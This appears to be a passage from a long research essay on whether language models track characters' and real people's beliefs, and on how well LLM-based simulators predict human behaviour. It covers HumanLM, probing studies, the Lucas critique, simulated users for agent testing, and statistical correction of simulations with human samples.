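Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of selected attention heads in the direction that the probe associated with "true for the character, false in reality". Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while random changes of the same kind had no effect. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Applying the direction found for beliefs to questions about actions raised accuracy in the false-belief stories from 30 to 40 per cent. The represented belief therefore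 affected predicted actions too, but the model still got most of the actions in these stories wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models' representations of other people's beliefs become more reliable in larger models. These representations also shift with prompt changes that shouldn't matter, which fits with how small changes to a story can disrupt the models' answers.

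### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced step by step how larger models, including Llama 3 70B, track what characters believe. In their stories, two people each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds.

Suppose a story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In a second story, the right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers ran the model on both stories, then took its internal activity from just before the answer in the second run and copied it into the first run. Copying activity from the late layers made the model answer "tea", but copying it from somewhat earlier layers made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the first story.

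The best explanation is that the earlier layers contained a reference, roughly "the first drink mentioned", and not yet the name of a drink. The model then used this reference to look up the drink in the story it was reading. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They found evidence of a similar process for sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". This process allows the model to add Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs.

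This is good evidence that the models were not just matching the story to a memorised answer, since no memorised answer would explain "beer". But each test used 80 simple examples that the model already answered correctly, and the questions were about beliefs, not actions.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the model's internal activity holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. Another part, where the question appears, determines whether the model answers with the colour Anna believes or the real one. Their experiments included base models, so chatbot training isn't necessary for this. *Mechanist* (2026) likewise found that mechanisms for handling beliefs develop during the original training on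 text. Nobody had to label the beliefs, as one would expect from the hidden-variable argument.

*Mechanist* also describes two opposite errors. In one, another person's belief distorts the model's answer about the facts. In the other, the model's own information overrides the person's belief. This second error is much like predicting that Mary will report mould she can't see.

### Beliefs and out-of-date photographs

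Language models may track beliefs with a mechanism that isn't specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three kinds of problem, mainly in the model Qwen2.5-14B. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another, someone photographs the truck before it moves. In the third, computer code saves a copy of a list before the list changes. In each case, the right answer comes from an out-of-date record, whether that is Alice's belief, the photograph or the saved copy.

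Largely the same attention heads signalled that the record no longer matched the world in problems about beliefs, photographs and code. The researchers measured the average change in these heads' activity between problems with an out-of-date record and problems with a current one. Adding the change measured on photographs to the model's activity shifted its answers about beliefs by 23.2 units, slightly more than the 20.9 from the change measured on beliefs, while the change measured on code shifted them by 15.6. These units are differences in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities.

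In people, by contrast, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs. A general mechanism isn't necessarily a bad one, since Alice's belief about the truck is an out-of-date record. The models were asked where Alice would go to find the truck, so the mechanism influenced a predicted action too.

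Alice's action was easy to predict, however, because she wants to find the truck and will go wherever she thinks it is. Unlike a photograph, a belief combines with a person's desires and other beliefs to produce behaviour. Keeping track of out-of-date information is only part of predicting what someone will do, and may be the part that models do best.

### Characters' beliefs and real people's beliefs

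In all of these experiments on internal activity, the researchers knew what the characters believed because they had written the stories, which state whether Noor saw the swap and whether Bob could observe Carla. The results show that a model can track a belief that a text ascribes to a character or makes easy to infer, and that this can affect its answers. This refutes the claim that a system trained only to predict text can't represent anything about beliefs.

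It doesn't follow that a model can find the unstated beliefs of real people. If the record of the 67-year-old woman contains only her age, her town and her "yes" to the interviewer, a probe can't reveal whether she had doubts. At best, it could recover the model's estimate of how often people like her have doubts. To check such estimates, researchers would need to know what many real people privately believed, and would probably have to rely on self-reports.

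Even a correct estimate of someone's doubt about a vaccine wouldn't be enough to predict what they will do, because people with the same doubt may want quite different things. SimpleToM's questions about behaviour have clear answers partly because almost nobody wants mouldy crisps.

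## Training simulators on mental states as well as responses

When researchers reminded a model what a fictional character knew, it predicted the character's actions better. A simulator of real people might also improve if it inferred their beliefs and wishes before answering for them. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to write the comments, reviews and emails that particular people would write.

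### Two ways to train a simulator

Suppose a newspaper reports that a clinic will open on Saturdays, and a regular reader comments, "How generous. Try answering the phone first." To train a simulator by imitation, researchers give the model the article and a profile of the reader, then adjust it to give each word of the real comment a higher probability. This training doesn't reward a differently worded comment that makes the same complaint.

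A reader's annoyance affects some of the words they write, but many depend more on their style. Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people's responses therefore picks up habits such as frequent emojis and misses the person's opinion.

Their own method, HumanLM, also trains the model to describe the reader's state of mind. The descriptions are of six kinds: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communication (sarcasm, for instance). Training works like this:

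1. The model receives the article and a profile, which another model has written from up to 20 of the reader's earlier comments.
2. The training program picks one of the six kinds at random, and the model writes four alternative descriptions. For belief, one might be "thinks the clinic ignores its patients".
3. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, acts as judge. It finds one to three key points in the real comment and scores the four descriptions from 0 to 1 by how well they match, with a penalty for unsupported additions.
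4. Reinforcement learning makes the descriptions that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.
5. The model also practises writing whole comments, reasoning about the reader's state of mind first, and the judge scores those comments against the real one.

After training, the model needs only the profile and the article to produce its reasoning and a comment.

### What HumanLM gained

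Wu and colleagues assembled six datasets with about 216,000 responses from about 26,000 people. The datasets contain YouTube comments on news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit opinions on personal dilemmas, comments on political blogs, messages to chatbots, and emails from the energy company Enron. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the simulated responses. The table gives the average scores across the six datasets, out of 100.

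| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| None, but reasons before responding | 8.4 |
| Imitation of responses | 6.5 |
| Imitation of generated thoughts and responses | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on responses | 10.3 |
| The same, but reasons before responding | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Training the model only to imitate people's responses made it score lower than it did with no training. It matched people's tone, but its responses were too long and often took the opposite side. In another method, GPT-5 mini generated thoughts that could have led to each real response, and the simulator learned to reproduce both the thoughts and the response. This recovered some of the loss, but the simulator still scored lower than the untrained model.

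HumanLM beat the best alternative by 16.3 per cent on average, with gains from 4.3 per cent for chatbot messages to 36 per cent for book reviews. But even 13.2 out of 100 is a low score. People don't respond to the same article in the same way twice, so nobody could score 100. Wu and colleagues don't report how well people would match their own earlier responses, so it's hard to tell how much simulators could still improve.

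The descriptions of mental states account for only part of HumanLM's lead over imitation. Reinforcement learning on responses alone, with reasoning, raised the score from 6.5 to 10.4, and adding the descriptions raised it by another 2.8 points. The comparison also favours reinforcement learning, because the models trained that way were trained on the kind of scoring that the test used.

On the Reddit data, HumanLM's descriptions matched people's stances better than those of the untrained model with reasoning (49.9 against 42.7), but matched their beliefs slightly worse (26.9 against 29.8).

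In a separate trial, 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the most similar for 41.4 per cent of participants, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model with reasoning and 27.9 per cent for reinforcement learning on responses. The trial didn't include an imitation model. The paper gives two figures for the share of participants who found HumanLM's response mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, 55.9 per cent in the introduction and 68.6 per cent in the results.

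The improvement may not carry over to other tasks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared HumanLM with untrained Qwen3-8B on SOUL, a set of 23 simulation tests, and found almost no difference overall (49.6 against 49.7). HumanLM did better on the tests taken from its own benchmark but worse on several others. On RealUserSim, which compares simulated and real conversations with chatbots, HumanLM scored 28.4 and the untrained model 44.4. The paper presents a rival simulator, but its results suggest that HumanLM learned more about particular kinds of text than about modelling people in general.

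### States inferred from the response

The most serious problem with HumanLM's "states" is that the judge compares them with what the person wrote, and nobody asked what the person was thinking. Suppose the training data included the 67-year-old woman's statement that she would get her flu vaccine. Although she doubts that the vaccine works, the judge would give "trusts the vaccine" a high score and "doubts that it works" a low one, so training would teach the model to miss her doubt.

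HumanLM's descriptions are better understood as summaries of what a response seems to express. These summaries can still help a model learn that two differently worded complaints are the same complaint, which imitation teaches poorly. But if two people write the same thing for different reasons, the judge will rate the same description highest for both, so this training can't resolve underdetermination.

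People's messages often leave out much of what they think. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One person asked for help preparing for a trip without mentioning their anxiety about travelling abroad. A judge model rated how well people's messages conveyed these thoughts, on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The messages averaged 3.22 for the reasons behind them, but only 2.00 for reactions to the previous reply.

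Three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to infer these notes from the conversations. Their guesses averaged 2.93 out of 5 for similarity to the real notes on reasons, and 2.54 on reactions. When the models could read the real notes, their scores for predicting people's next messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because someone who has noted that an answer was too generic will probably ask for a more specific one. Still, it shows that people's real thoughts contain information about their behaviour that models fail to get from the conversation.

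Generated mental states can also help predict real people's judgements. In *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 50 people discussed a personal problem with several chatbots and rated the help they got. Language models then predicted the ratings. Qwen3-235B's predictions of how far the chatbot had helped to resolve the problem had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings when it saw only the conversation, and 0.49 when it also saw a profile of the person. Adding a generated account of the person's thoughts, feelings and goals raised the correlation to 0.57. Predictions of most other ratings also improved, although GPT-4 got slightly worse at predicting how empathetic people found the chatbot. Ratings are a better check on a simulated state than messages are, because someone may thank a chatbot politely and then give it a low rating.

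### The same researcher on a new topic

If a model has learned how someone thinks, it should be able to apply that to a subject the person hasn't written about. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers to test this. They extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each paper's introduction. Models then had to write these four parts as the author would, for a paper on the author's most recent topic.

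The main experiments covered 100 of the authors. GPT-5 nano scored the results from 1 to 5 on five measures of consistency with the author's thinking, such as whether the text kept the author's usual assumptions and avoided methods the author had criticised. The table gives the average of the five scores, grouped by which earlier work the model could read.

| Model | No history | Another author's work | Author's work on other topics | Author's work on the same topic |
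|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.09 | 2.88 | 3.12 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.52 | 3.36 | 3.56 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.63 | 3.81 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.40 |

Gu and colleagues emphasise that an author's own work helped more than another author's. But most of that difference arose because another author's work lowered the scores. The author's work on other topics raised scores by only about 0.03 on average compared with no history. Switching to the author's work on the same topic added another 0.33.

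This pattern suggests that the model is imitating the author's papers. An author who prefers general theories to practical applications will probably show that preference in papers on many topics, so a model that recognised the preference should benefit from any of those papers. Papers on the same topic also contain methods, technical terms and problems that the model can copy without understanding why the author chose them.

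Other explanations are possible. The papers on the same topic were usually newer, so they may have reflected changes in the author's thinking. An author may also have beliefs that are relevant to only one topic, such as a suspicion that a popular dataset is unreliable. Comparing these papers with another author's papers on the same topic would be useful. If the other author's papers helped just as much, the model would be learning about the topic rather than the person.

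The scores also seem to depend heavily on how well a model writes about research in general. GPT-5.1 scored 4.18 with no information about the author, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.71 even when it could read the author's real answer. Three senior doctoral students, however, judged that GPT-5.1 had transferred the author's way of thinking in only 2 per cent of cases when it had papers on other topics, and 4 per cent when it had papers on the same topic.

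Imitation training again made models sound more like people while making them worse in other respects. When Gu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on all the authors' work, its score for word overlap with the real papers rose from 23.1 to 27.2, but its average score for consistency with the authors' thinking fell from 3.52 to 2.87.

A paper's introduction is also an edited argument, so the benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce the author's published reasoning, which may differ from how the author came up with the idea.

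### Beliefs set by equations and simulators

Researchers can specify a person's beliefs in advance instead of guessing them from text. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this with criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In the paper's game, the prosecution reveals evidence in three rounds, and a language model playing the court updates its belief that the defendant is guilty.

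One of the equations they used comes from the economist David Grether. For a choice between guilt and innocence, it can be written as

odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. When α and β are both 1, the equation gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Suppose the court starts with a 20 per cent belief in guilt, or odds of 0.25, and hears evidence of strength 4. A court that follows Bayes' rule ends at 50 per cent. One that underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, ends at 33 per cent. One that gives too little weight to its starting belief, with α at 0.5, ends at 67 per cent.

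Large models could roughly follow such rules when the prompt described them, but small ones often couldn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models with a reward of

1 − |model's belief − belief given by the equation|.

When tested on parameter values outside the training range, the models had an average error 26.5 per cent lower than before training. Llama 3.1 8B's average error, for example, fell from 0.237 to 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1.

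This shows that language models can learn to follow a theory of belief, but the target beliefs came from equations rather than from anyone in the courtroom. The researchers also fitted Grether's equation to verdicts from 446 court sessions and put the resulting values into the prompts. The stronger models matched real verdicts about 4.7 to 9.1 per cent better with these prompts than with prompts that described the judge's persona.

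Verdicts alone can't show that the fitted beliefs were the real ones. A court that underreacts to evidence may acquit the same defendants as a court that weighs evidence correctly but demands more certainty before convicting.

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used invented mental states to train better assistants. Its simulator gives an imaginary user a changing set of goals, concerns and moods, and writes the user's messages from them. A second model sees these hidden states and writes helpful replies. The assistant then learns to produce the same replies from the conversation alone.

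The training made three small models better at following users' preferences, but had mixed effects on their reasoning about beliefs. On paired stories like the one about Noor and the oat milk, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 18.5 to 43.3 per cent for beliefs and from 39.5 to 57.3 per cent for actions. Qwen2.5-7B also improved, while OLMo 3 7B's accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for beliefs and 7.0 for actions.

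Wang and colleagues write that the simulated states are "not measurements of a real user's mental state". A reply can therefore suit the simulated user even if no real person who wrote the same messages would have had those thoughts. They recommend that future work look for ways to learn real users' intentions.

### Better evidence of what people think

Simulators can already learn from what people report about their own thoughts. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS on the notes from ThoughtTrace, so that it writes a person's private thought before each message. The larger version scored 65.7 on SOUL, slightly above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. But the overall score doesn't show how much the notes helped, because they came from only 2,155 conversations and an earlier stage of training used 21.2 million examples without them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes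 a similar approach, training the simulator to match people's own evaluations of each reply.

Think-aloud recordings, in which people describe their thoughts while they work on a task, could help distinguish between explanations of the same choice. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, recorded 72 people as they chose between gambles. A language model looked for a formula to describe each person's choices, once with the recordings and once without. The formulas it found with the recordings predicted other choices significantly better on average, and for 69.4 per cent of people the two formulas were of different types. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since two searches using the same choices might also produce different types of formula.

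Records of thoughts for training simulators have to come from people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* found that models' imitations of students thinking aloud were too coherent, wordy and confident. But Jin and colleagues point out that people can report only the thoughts they are aware of, and that writing down their thoughts may change them.

Repeated interviews could show when a thought arose. If the 67-year-old woman first mentions her doubts after missing her appointment, they may be an excuse. If she mentioned them to another interviewer in September, before she missed it, they are more likely to have influenced what she did. Asking her the same questions again a few weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with 1,052 Americans, would also show how much her answers vary.

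Money can give people a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose researchers ask the woman how likely it is that official figures will show the vaccine prevented at least half of serious flu cases in her age group that winter. If she answers with a probability p, they pay her

$20 × [1 − (outcome − p)²],

where the outcome is 1 if the figures show this and 0 if they don't. Suppose she privately thinks the chance is 40 per cent. If she says so, she can expect $15.20 on average. If she says 90 per cent to please the interviewer, she can expect only $10.20. Any answer other than her real belief lowers her expected payment.

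To interpret her answer, researchers still have to assume something about how she makes choices, because someone who dislikes risk may move her answer towards 50 per cent. The method also works only for beliefs that researchers can later check against a fact. No official figure could show whether she was afraid of the needle, so a simulator would still have to learn about fears and wishes from what people say about themselves.

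## Predicting behaviour when circumstances change

Many forecasts don't require knowing what people privately believe or fear, which takes a lot of work to find out. A bus company that wants to know how many people will drive to work next Tuesday can look at how many drove last Tuesday. But if the company changes the fare, the number will depend on why people were driving.

### Two towns with the same traffic

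Suppose that in each of two towns, 1,000 people drive to work even though they could take a bus. In the first town, 800 of them find the bus too expensive and 200 find it unsafe. In the second, the numbers are reversed. The traffic counts are identical, and a model trained on these counts would correctly predict 1,000 drivers in each town tomorrow.

Suppose both towns make the bus free, and this persuades half of the people who object to the price to switch. In the first town 400 people switch, and in the second only 100. If the towns instead put a guard on every bus, and this persuaded half of the people who feel unsafe, the result would be reversed.

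| Policy | People who switch in the first town | People who switch in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Free fares | 400 | 100 |
| A guard on every bus | 100 | 400 |

Someone with only the traffic counts would have no reason to expect different results in the two towns. A forecast of 250 for free fares, halfway between the real figures, would be wrong by 150 in each town.

A language model may have more information to use. If people in the second town have complained online about fights on the late bus, a model could use those complaints to predict that free fares will do little there. Its forecast has to depend on how many people are afraid, even if the model has no experience of fear.

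Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose giving simulated people particular resources, information and preferences, then exploring what they do in new scenarios. A researcher could simulate 800 drivers who object to the fare and 200 who are afraid. But someone would first have to find out what share of real drivers belongs in each group, because the wrong mix would make the forecast wrong however realistic each simulated driver was.

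### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists compared government policies using large statistical models fitted to past data. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

Free fares leave the drivers' reasons as they were. Lucas's argument goes further, because a new policy can also change what people expect, and so change how they respond. One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that thinks the credit is permanent can buy whenever it likes, but a firm that thinks it will soon end has a reason to buy now. In Lucas's simplified model, the extra equipment that firms want when the credit comes in is proportional to

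1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year. If the credit is available this year, p is the chance that it will be available next year too. If it isn't, q is the chance that it will be available next year. Lucas used 0.14 for r and 0.15 for δ.

| What firms expect | p | q | Effect, compared with a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|
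| The credit is permanent once introduced | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It lasts a year and returns after about five | 0 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| It comes and goes every other year | 0 | 1 | about 7 |

Lucas expected somewhat smaller differences in practice, because firms take more than a year to adjust. Even so, economists who treated a temporary credit as permanent could greatly underestimate its effect.

Lucas made the same point about inflation. In past data, unexpectedly high inflation could go with high output, which seemed to mean that governments could raise output by accepting more inflation. In his model, the pattern arises because sellers partly mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. If a government keeps inflation high to raise output, sellers come to expect it and stop making the mistake, and the extra output disappears.

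Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains that Lucas trusted only models based on people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. As its title indicates, the models later economists built to this standard may also be subject to his critique. Lucas thought people's responses were predictable when a government followed a rule they understood, because the forecaster would then know what people expected.

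### Forecasts beyond the data

*Predicting human behaviour* (Stafford, 2026) describes a talk in which Dokyun Lee made a similar criticism of language models. Newton's mechanics can predict the path of a ball in New York and a rocket in Kenya because the same causes act on both. Lee argues that language models capture patterns in what people have already done and written, but not the causes behind them. If so, they would be least reliable in new situations, where forecasts are most useful.

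One reader of Stafford's post objected that models of crowds and crime already make reasonably accurate predictions, and that language models might improve them. Novelty is also a matter of degree. GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished survey experiments that were new to it but probably resembled many experiments described in its training data.

In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) tested how much this resemblance matters. They studied a method in which a small language model turns a text into a list of numbers and a regression learns to predict people's responses from those numbers. One dataset contained descriptions of 777 diseases and people's average ratings of their severity. When the researchers withheld a random third of the diseases, the predicted and real ratings correlated at about 0.7. When they withheld the third with the highest or the lowest ratings,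 the predictions were badly wrong and reversed the average trend.

They explain the risk with an imaginary study of sleep. Suppose a method that relies on similar descriptions has data on people with no sleep deprivation and people with moderate deprivation. For strong deprivation, it will predict roughly the moderate result, because that is the most similar case in its data. A simple theory that people perform worse the less they sleep would predict a further decline. If the researchers had withheld the moderate condition instead, both approaches would have looked equally good.

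A high score on random held-out cases doesn't show that a method has found the right relationship. Schlegelmilch and Dome replaced the disease ratings with a V-shaped version, in which very mild and very severe diseases had similar values. The method still achieved a correlation of 0.38 on a random held-out third of the cases.

These tests used small, old language models to supply numbers for a regression, so the reversals don't show that a current chatbot would make the same mistake. Withholding cases by their outcome is also a very hard test, but it can be realistic. For example, a bus company that has always charged between £1 and £3 has no record of how people behave when the fare is zero.

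### Changing one detail of a prompt

In a real experiment, a researcher can change a product's price and keep the shop and the shoppers the same. When a language model simulates the shoppers, it has to fill in any details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that these details can change with the price.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details about purchases of 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the usual price. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

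Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans. Real people became less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated shoppers became more willing at first and then less willing, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero. This reaction is sensible if a low price suggests that the milk is about to go off, but it isn't the effect of price alone.

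The prompt could stand for two different questions:

- p(purchase | price = $2) is the chance that someone buys when the price happens to be $2.
- p(purchase | do(price = $2)) is the chance that someone buys when a researcher sets the price at $2 and changes nothing else.

Most of the text that models learn from describes prices that shops chose for a reason. When a researcher means to ask how much people would buy if only the price changed, a model may instead predict how much people buy when a shop has chosen that price. A better model can't solve this by itself, because when the two answers differ, no single response to the prompt can be right for both questions. A prompt about a free bus has the same problem, since it may suggest a special promotion or a city with unusually good public transport.

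Adding detail about the simulated people helps only up to a point. Describing shoppers' characteristics, such as age and income, improved the results on average. But when the researchers fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, so they were far more attentive to that price than real shoppers are. In another test, adding personal traits one measure at a time first reduced the error and then increased it.

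Telling the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price was randomly drawn, worked better. The table gives the average difference between the predicted and real share of people who would buy, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points. The fine-tuned models were trained and tested with the same kind of prompt.

| GPT-4o mini | Experiment not described | Experiment described |
|---|---|---|
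| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on people's answers about other products | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned on those answers and unrelated Amazon data | 0.233 | 0.120 |

The model's role also differed between the two prompts. It was a customer in one and an expert in predicting customers in the other, which may account for some of the improvement. Training on real people's answers reduced the error much more than the description did.

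A model can also respond wrongly to a change that should matter. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models don't react as people do when a small rewording changes the meaning of a question.

### Opinions over several rounds

Researchers simulate debates on social media to test, for example, whether a change to a site would reduce polarisation. Simulated users read each other's messages, update their opinions and write new messages, so each round creates the circumstances for the next. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested one step of this process. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic and asked again. Six models then simulated each participant.

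When the models had the person's real first opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias. Their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The simulated people changed their minds more often than real people, but usually by less. All six models failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing.

The wording of the topic affected some models more than it affected people. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people lowered their support by 0.54 points after reading the comments when the statement favoured a universal basic income, but their support hardly changed when the statement opposed it. Real people's support fell by similar amounts with both wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points.

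When the models had to guess people's first opinions from their demographic details, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the range of opinions wrong, and their simulated changes of mind were then wrong too. This is a problem for longer simulations, because only the first round can start from opinions real people gave. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may compound from round to round, an effect they call simulation drift.

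The study measured only one round, so the drift over several rounds is an inference from its results. If a simulation wrongly moved 10 per cent of the people who still held strong opinions to milder ones in each round, 59 per cent of the original group would still hold strong opinions after five rounds and 35 per cent after ten. A new design for the site would then seem to reduce polarisation even if it had no effect. Running the simulation without the new design would reveal some of this error, but the design would still be tested on fewer people with strong opinions than it should be.

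### Simulated customers

Developers often test AI agents, such as customer service programs, on simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this method by giving 451 people and 31 simulators the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with one of them.

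The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to provide all the details at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. About 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and the simulated customers were less likely to complain when something went wrong. GPT-5.1 also rated conversations more generously than the people who took part in them.

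The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on the researchers' scale of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. A version of HumanLM, the simulator trained to describe people's states of mind, scored 46.9. Zhou and colleagues think small specialised models like this one had trouble following the complex instructions. When they tried to correct the differences by telling GPT-5 mini how to behave more like a real customer, its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

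The human participants were also role-playing, since they had no real flight to change. A customer who could lose money may be less patient than a paid volunteer, in which case the real gap would be larger.

### Ranking and piloting

A developer choosing between two agents may not mind if simulated customers make both look better than they are, as long as the better one still ranks first. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. Developers can do this without an account of what customers think.

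*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar use in research, simulating many possible experiments to help pick the few worth running with people. This is an inexpensive way to find confusing instructions or a promising treatment, but models can show effects too readily. In one large comparison it cites, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects in published studies, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

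Suppose 10 of 100 possible messages work, and a model has both of those rates. It would pick about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't, so only about 10 per cent of its picks would work, no better than choosing at random. This is close to a worst case, because both rates are the highest that any model reached. Ranking the messages by the size of the predicted effect could still be useful.

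A forecaster needs to know people's reasons to rank some policies but not others. Free fares will attract at least as many drivers as half-price fares in both towns, whatever their reasons for driving. But free fares will attract more drivers than guards would in the first town and fewer in the second, so a simulation that got the drivers' reasons wrong would put the wrong policy first.

A pilot scheme avoids the problem. If the second town's council offered free travel to 200 randomly chosen drivers, about 20 would switch. The council would then know, without asking drivers for their reasons, that free fares have little effect there.

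### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

A pilot and a simulation can also work together. Suppose a model has a profile of each of the 1,000 drivers in the second town and predicts that 40 per cent will switch if the bus is free. By chance, the 200 drivers in the pilot include slightly more people who object to the price, and 12 per cent of them switch. For those same 200 drivers, the model had predicted 42 per cent. It was therefore 30 percentage points too high, and the corrected forecast for the whole town is

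40 + (12 − 42) = 10 per cent,

which is the true figure. The model was badly wrong about how many people would switch, but it was right that the pilot group was a little readier to switch than the town as a whole. That information made the forecast better than the pilot result alone.

Hullman and colleagues describe a general version of this method:

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the human sample − simulated average for everyone).

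The number λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. If λ is 1, the formula gives the 10 per cent above, and if λ is 0, the simulation has no effect and the formula gives 12 per cent. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless simulation gets a weight near zero.

Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider randomised experiments in which researchers have a prediction for every participant but observe only some of the real outcomes. They show that, under suitable conditions, the estimated treatment effect is unbiased and the predictions can reduce its random error.

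How much a simulation adds depends on how well it predicts differences between individuals. With a very large number of simulated responses and the best choice of λ, an average based on n people is as precise as one based on

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real responses. If ρ is 0.35, 200 people are worth about 228, and if it is 0.7, they are worth about 392. The gains so far have been at the lower end. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the human sample worth at most 11,275.

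Without a correction, simulated answers can bias an estimate even when most of them are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a case in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate biased an estimate by about 30 per cent, because the errors were not spread evenly. For example, a model that slightly overestimates donations by one party's supporters and underestimates donations by the other's can get the average right but the difference between the parties wrong.

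The human sample also has to face the new conditions. Suppose the council checked the model against 200 drivers who still had to pay the fare. The model would correctly predict that none of them would switch, so the correction would be zero. The forecast for free fares would stay at 40 per cent, four times the true figure.

Even a pilot with free fares may not reproduce everything about the policy. Nobody will sell their car because of a one-month pilot, but some people might if they believed the bus would be free for good. As with Lucas's tax credit, the effect depends on how long people expect the change to last, so the council would have to find out or assume what they expect.
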